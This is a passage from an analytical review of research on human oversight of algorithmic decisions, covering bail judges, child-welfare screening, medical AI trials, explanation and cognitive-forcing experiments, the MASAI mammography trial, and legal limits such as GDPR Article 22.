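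Soldiers may have only seconds to decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age to the cadets and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

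In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0 percent of the time. These percentages are based on all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is probably misleading. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in about four rounds out of nine, so the 236 cadets would have received advice in roughly 524 easy rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. It therefore apparently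 counts cadets as rejecting good advice even when they had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' lower rate of bad switches is more credible. They were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they probably had more correct answers to abandon, yet they abandoned fewer. Their training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets also behaved roughly as someone with a sensible threshold for switching would. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

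### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

An official may overrule a system for some people and defer to it for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called this "selective adherence" and tested it in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In one experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person they were judging. The effect was about the same whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

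Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. By then, a scandal had broken over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but an effect found in one experiment and not in the next needs more evidence.

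Judges in Kentucky received recommendations to release certain defendants without money bail. Albright (2023) found that judges varied in how closely they followed these recommendations, and that the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. (The abstract of her 2025 version does not mention this result.) In the child-welfare agency that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, by contrast, staff seemed about equally willing to follow the system for Black and white children.

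Selective adherence may not show up in a count of total errors. A caseworker might correct wrongful refusals only for claimants who remind her of her own family. If more than half of her overrides are right, the agency will make fewer errors overall, but the other claimants will be wrongly refused as often as before.

### Judges with risk scores

Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not demand money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change, and estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions near the line by 30 to 40 percent.

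The risk calculation had not changed, so judges already using it had learned nothing new about the defendants. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom a judge hardly needs a score to recognise as low-risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime.

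Fear of blame may also lead people to follow a system's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges standing for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or committed new crimes changed little. How often a judge overrules a system is therefore a poor measure of how often she thinks it is wrong.

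Judges may also overrule a risk score because they have aims other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and that they were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have traditionally regarded as less to blame. This leniency counts as an error when sentences are judged by reoffending.

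The best evidence on whether overrides help comes from bail hearings in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the law tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. To separate judges who predict badly from those who prefer to release more or fewer people, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 out of 100 defendants, it estimates how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 whom the algorithm ranked as safest.

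Like the researchers in New York, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to make up for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, here by extrapolating from defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They found similar results with several methods of extrapolation and definitions of misconduct.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

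The successful judges would be hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues think the difference lies in how the judges used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, the researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges using only the information in the file. The successful judges did better than their imitation, so they were probably noticing something useful that was not in the file. The others did worse than theirs, as the judges in New York had.

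In a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could observe only some of what the judges knew.

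Research from other fields is also mixed. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not apply.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

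Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better at spotting certain mistakes. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from county records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

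For a time, a software fault fed the model incorrect data, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

Workers often recognised that a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of cases where the correct score was higher, but in only about 30 percent of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15 percent of the others. When a call should have been a mandatory screen-in, workers were also about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was far too low as if it was correct.

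The workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 43 percent of the calls that the software had marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all the calls it marked as mandatory. Some of these overrides may have been reasonable, because workers also had to consider recent investigations and the staff available. When they followed a mistaken flag, they may have thought it less harmful to investigate a safe family than to ignore a child in danger.

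These workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, and they could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's data were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who started later would do as well. Many of the errors were small, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would respond to a serious malfunction.

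Green concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight that policies require of them, but Allegheny is at least a partial exception. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also describes the research as mixed and cites other cases where operators caught a system's errors.

The results from Allegheny and the bail courts are compatible because they concern different kinds of disagreement. The judges were mostly overruling a tool that worked as its designers intended, while the child-welfare workers were responding to incorrect data. Someone with the correct data can spot that kind of mistake even if they predict outcomes no better than the model. A person could therefore be valuable when a system malfunctions and slightly harmful the rest of the time. To decide whether to keep a human reviewer, an organisation would have to know how often the system malfunctions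 and how much damage results.

### When people leave the tool unused

Laboratory experiments usually show participants the machine's advice, but people at work may never ask for it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices to receive an AI stethoscope or continue as usual. The stethoscope records a patient's heart activity for 15 seconds and checks it for signs of heart failure and two other conditions.

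After a year, practices with the AI-enabled stethoscope had not diagnosed significantly more heart failure than the others (incidence rate ratio 0.94, 95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes this mainly to many doctors not using it consistently. In some practices its use declined over time because it added steps to appointments and did not work well with the electronic records. The 972 users carried out 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. This was fewer than two for every 100 registered patients, so even an excellent device would have had little effect on the total number of diagnoses.

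Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were nearly twice as likely as other patients to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure. But doctors chose whom to examine, presumably people with symptoms, so some of these patients would have received the diagnosis anyway.

The doctors may have trusted the device but lacked the time to use it, so it would be a mistake to call this algorithm aversion. For a patient with undetected heart failure, though, the result is the same as if her doctor had rejected correct advice.

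### Whether the two together beat the better one

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, had better results. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

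The experimental results are what we would expect if people mostly kept their own answers and only sometimes took advice. Someone more accurate than the system can safely keep most of her answers and gain from its occasional good suggestion, while someone less accurate loses by ignoring it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, giving people the final say will now reduce accuracy more often.

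Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide more detail about how this happens. They analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis, fake videos and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. Their averages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 cases in which a person could compare her own answer with the AI's:

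| First answers | Cases | People ended up right | People ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 210 | 71 (took the advice) | 139 (rejected it) |
| AI wrong, person right | 130 | 104 (rejected the advice) | 26 (took it) |

The advice therefore corrected 71 answers and spoiled 26, a net gain of 45. If people had always followed the AI, it would have corrected 210 and spoiled 130, a larger net gain of 80.

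Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides when the two disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, which by these averages would make it roughly as accurate as the AI alone. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

Some teams of people and AI systems do better than either would alone. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one phase, each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and gave a final answer. Teams did better with the AI than either did alone, and in 5.5 percent of cases they found the right answer when neither the people nor the AI had it at first. The organisers had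 deliberately written questions on which people and AI systems had different weaknesses, which probably helped. The players were also experts who competed repeatedly and could learn which systems to trust, and their error rate in this phase fell from 28 to 18 percent over the rounds.

In another phase, AI systems answered on the team's behalf, but the players could silence a system for the rest of a game. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing this than they would have by leaving their systems on, but they usually acted too late, after the system had already lost them points.

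### Relying too much and too little

Research on automation bias finds that people accept wrong advice, and research on algorithm aversion finds that they reject good advice. The same person can do both, because the two mistakes occur on different cases. In the averages from Berger and colleagues, people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 20 percent of the time and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 66 percent of the time. Keeping a wrong answer was over five times as common overall, partly because the AI was right in most disagreements.

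The balance between the two mistakes probably depends on when people see the advice. People who have already given an answer may want to defend it, and the quiz players were especially stubborn if a machine had given the same answer. When one of the two AI systems repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team rejected the right one 64.5 percent of the time. The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion before giving their own answer, and they followed wrong suggestions far more often. But answering first does not always protect people, since the doctors in the heart-sound study often gave the right answer and then abandoned it.

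Berger and colleagues distinguish between a person's general willingness to take advice and her ability to tell good advice from bad. If she becomes more willing, she will reject less good advice but accept more bad advice, so a campaign against either automation bias or aversion can increase the other. She can reduce both mistakes only by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

Which change matters more depends on the task. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. They would have done much better just by taking more of its advice. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive or negative were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI. They were already about equally ready to accept and reject advice, so they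 had little to gain from trusting the AI more or less. To do much better, they would have had to recognise which of its suggestions were wrong.

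## What has been tried to improve human oversight

A safeguard that makes people reject more of a system's mistakes may also make them reject more of its correct answers, so researchers have to test it both when the system is wrong and when it is right. Many safeguards perform well in one of these cases and worse in the other.

### Explanations

If the benefits agency's system gave a reason for each refusal, a caseworker might notice when the reason was bad. In early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions, which seemed to confirm this. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. Anything that persuaded participants to agree with the AI would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanation.

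Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument.

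Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence figure alone improved people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, people who saw them were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for people working without the AI and 84 percent for the AI itself. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when one of the researchers had written them by hand. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

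In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute earlier failures to reduce overreliance to the kind of explanation tested. If checking an AI's answer takes as much effort as doing the task, people may as well accept the answer. In their experiment, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

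On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. Routes described in words, which are harder to check, helped less.

Explanations were easy to check in these mazes because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. A caseworker who reads "earnings too high" has nothing to check. "Earnings of 1,240 in March, from the payslip on page 4" is more useful, because she can turn to page 4 and see whether the system misread the payslip.

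*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes similar findings. Valerie Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations based on examples improved people's decisions, while showing how much each feature had counted did not. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

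Lumbroso proposes that every important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it. For example, an agency's system might record that it would have granted a claim if March earnings had been below 1,100. An auditor could then change the earnings figure and see whether the decision changed. Lumbroso illustrates the idea mainly with his own software projects, so its ability to improve caseworkers' decisions remains to be tested.

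Fluent explanations seem riskier for people who know less about the subject. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. With a language model's explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13 percent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same starting level, the explanations improve laypeople's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but medical students were more inclined to defer to it.

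### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing tries to change how people approach the advice, so it does not depend on the explanation being easy to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each. An AI system, which identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time, suggested replacements. In some versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, participants had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

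| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

People followed 48 percent of the wrong suggestions with forcing, compared with 64 percent when the advice appeared at once. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they also rejected a few more correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

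By these figures, forcing does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough, because the five-point loss in the last row could be partly due to chance. It would be lower where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people's rate of getting the whole replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the rate for others rose from 3 to 6. The two groups improved almost equally at spotting the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent respectively.

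The simplest kind of forcing is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation, and the results are mixed. In the skin experiment, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first, and Columbia DBMI reports that even doctors did so. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not help.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with the help of GPT-4, either seeing the AI's analysis first or giving their own first. They instructed the model to compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent after seeing the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next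 steps alone, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The skin experiment and this trial are compatible if seeing advice first mainly makes people more willing to follow it. GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent on these cases, while doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 percent, so deferring to it more would usually have helped. The heart-sound result is harder to explain this way, because the system in that study was failing.

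The order also affected the AI's answers. When the doctor went first, the model was given her answers before it produced a list that was supposed to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when she went first, but 3 percent when the AI went first. A second opinion is less useful if it copies the first, so an organisation that wants people to judge first should also hide their answers from the model until it has given its own.

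Everett and colleagues think their workflow explains why doctors improved, because an earlier trial with the same cases and ordinary GPT-4 found no significant gain. But the two trials used different doctors. The 75 percent baseline is what doctors in the second-opinion group scored before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of their later improvement may have come from looking at the cases again.

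### Confidence signals

Showing people how confident an AI is in its advice could help them tell good advice from bad, provided the confidence figure is accurate. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews gave inaccurate figures at first, a common fault, and they had to correct these before the experiment. No group saw the recommendations without the confidence figures, so the figures' own effect is unknown. In the meal experiment, a message about the AI's confidence, shown when it was unsure, made no significant difference to people who could already see an explanation.

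*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate signal. It had the same lead researcher as the earlier trial in which doctors received flawed advice from GPT-4o. In the new trial, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors received a "nudge", meaning a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

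Three language models set the colour, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated their confidence in the recommendation:

- Red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100 percent.
- Green meant that all three were 100 percent confident.

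The doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. This is one of the better results for reducing automation bias, because it comes from a randomised trial with doctors and blinded assessors. However, the overall score does not show how many planted errors the doctors caught. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points, but the nudge may also have affected the doctors' work on the other three. The trial also does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

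The traffic light also might not work as well on mistakes that ChatGPT makes unprompted. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating the advice, and a model can probably spot a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. The other two came from different companies, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An unprompted error might therefore get an orange or even a green light. If doctors stop checking when they see green, the signal could make those errors harder to catch.

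### Training, accountability and planted errors

Knowing about automation bias does not make people immune to it. The doctors in the earlier trial had taken a course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. No untrained doctors took part, so the course may have prevented a larger gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI training, but this does not show that training helps people detect errors.

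Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In the skin experiment, experienced doctors could compare the AI's explanation with what they already knew, while laypeople had little to compare it with. An agency that wants its staff to catch errors in benefit decisions might therefore do better to teach them about irregular earnings than about how language models work.

Some experiments suggest that people can check automated advice more carefully when they have a reason to. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a flight simulation made fewer automation bias errors if they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Money may have a similar effect. In a maze experiment with 114 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

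At work, people may follow a system to avoid blame, as some judges do with risk scores. To reward accuracy instead, an agency would have to re-examine a random sample of cases in which its caseworkers followed the system, as well as cases in which they overrode it.

An organisation could also slip known errors into a reviewer's work. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. In laboratory baggage searches, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets when targets became rare again.

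The earlier arithmetic for the agency's good system suggests a limit. The system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims, and a caseworker who sets her threshold to make the fewest errors catches about ten. Suppose the agency plants another 100 mistakes and she adjusts her threshold to the new error rate of about 2 percent:

| | Real mistakes caught | Correct decisions wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|
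| No planted mistakes | about 10 | about 5 |
| 100 planted mistakes | about 17 | about 16 |

The reviewer catches seven more real mistakes but wrongly overturns eleven more correct decisions. The planted mistakes have made her more suspicious without making her any better at telling correct decisions from mistaken ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is at least one and a half times as bad as creating one. The calculation leaves out any improvement in her judgement that feedback might bring.

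Planted mistakes may be more useful for measuring oversight. If a reviewer catches 17 of 100 planted mistakes, the agency learns that its safeguard is weak, which it could not have learned from how often she agrees with the system. But the planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove them before a letter goes out.

### Assigning readings by risk

Swedish researchers got better results by reorganising the work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored the mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers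 by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the new procedure found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51) and reduced the number of readings by 44.2 percent. If the reduction came only from dropping second readings, about 12 percent of the mammograms were still read twice.

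Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
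| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a fall of 12 percent. The difference could easily be chance, because the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. AusDoc's headline nevertheless presents it as a proven reduction. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly did so.

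The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. For every 1,000 women, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers, while only about 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may have made treatment easier. Some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The reported results do not establish whether fewer women will die.

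Unlike simply adding a reviewer, the procedure concentrates second readings on the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have a cancer that a radiologist could see, and 60 of them are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. A second reader of those 1,000 mammograms would see a cancer in about one of every 17. Among the other 9,000, only about one in 450 would show a cancer, and people are bad at finding things that rare. In MASAI, time saved on low-risk mammograms could go to other patients.

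Risk scores could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. If the system gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist will read the scan, and the score may reassure her. MASAI did not remove this danger, but counting interval cancers let the researchers check whether missed cancers had become much more common overall. Radiologists may defer to the AI too often and still find more cancers than they would without it.

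Other trials suggest that arrangements besides assigning readings by risk can also work well. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI did not reduce the number of cancers found in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, that trial also tested AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists did not know the AI's results, but a high enough score could send a mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8 percent higher with AI support. MASAI combined risk scores with marks on the image, so it cannot show how much of its benefit came from assigning readings by risk.

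A benefits agency could copy this way of assigning work fairly easily, by giving risky refusals to two caseworkers and the rest to one. Measuring missed errors would be harder, because a missed tumour usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, whereas a claimant who is wrongly refused may borrow money and never appeal. Instead of counting interval cancers, the agency would have to reopen a random sample of refusals, investigate them properly and count the errors.

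### What people like and what works

The measures people like are often different from the ones that help. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70 percent of participants on the beer task found the AI's help useful when it came with hand-written explanations that included a counter-argument when the AI was unsure, compared with 57 percent when it came with only a confidence figure. Participants were no more accurate with the explanations. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked a version more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

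A tool that people like can also improve their work. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the share of doctors open to using AI for complex cases rose from 91 to 99 percent, and their diagnoses improved too. But a hospital with only the survey results could not have distinguished this tool from a persuasive one that made diagnoses worse.

Ordinary explanations have therefore improved people's attitudes more than their accuracy, except when they made an error easy to see. Cognitive forcing changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on the total. The nudge improved doctors' reasoning about fictitious patients, and accountability reduced errors in a simulator. MASAI provides the strongest evidence, because it followed real patients for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed.

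## Which limits on automated decisions the argument supports

Legislators still rely heavily on individual reviewers, although few of the measures designed to help them have reduced the total number of errors. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means or give rights to the people affected. Another 14 emphasise that staff must be free to depart from the system's recommendation. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

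Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, people generally cannot do what the policies ask, and an agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "confirm". Second, the promise of human review makes officials and the public more willing to accept a poor system. Green argues that if an agency does not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

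The second flaw remains even where reviewers are some help, as they were in Allegheny County. If an agency promises that a caseworker will check every claim but doesn't know how many mistakes she catches, it is offering reassurance it cannot support. And review can only correct errors, so a police force could check every facial-recognition match flawlessly and still use the technology to follow people without good reason.

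### Reassurance and blame

Green's main example of false reassurance is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The scores rated him as high risk, and Loomis objected that he could not challenge them because the company kept its method secret.

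In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if they exercised their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It also accepted that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores. Green thinks this reasoning is circular, because a tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a tool that is not allowed to change any is useless.

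The ruling is slightly more permissive than this suggests, since judges may consider a score when deciding whether a low-risk offender could safely avoid prison. But they may not use it to determine who goes to prison, and it is hard to see how a score could influence one decision without influencing the other. To follow the ruling, a judge would also have to know how much the score had affected her, and people are bad at judging that.

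Human oversight also affects who gets blamed when an automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to the system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, though that person may have had little control over what happened. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

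In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Federal investigators also blamed her inattention, but they criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Vasquez was at fault, but punishing only her does not change the tedious job that made inattention likely for other drivers too.

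Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, officers have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. The investigators should have been more careful, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such a poor source of suspects.

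In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the research on monitoring. They argued that reliable but imperfect systems are the worst to supervise, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. With a few exceptions, they would therefore keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task. When a tool is that good, lapses in supervision do less harm because there are few mistakes to miss.

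This is a useful rule for an agency that plans to rely on its staff to catch errors, but it may exclude some helpful tools. A system that is slightly worse than people can still improve their decisions if it makes different mistakes and they know when to rely on it. Zerilli and his colleagues partly allow for this. They prefer to divide the work, so that the machine does the parts it is very good at and people do the rest.

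### The law in late 2026

The most influential restriction on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

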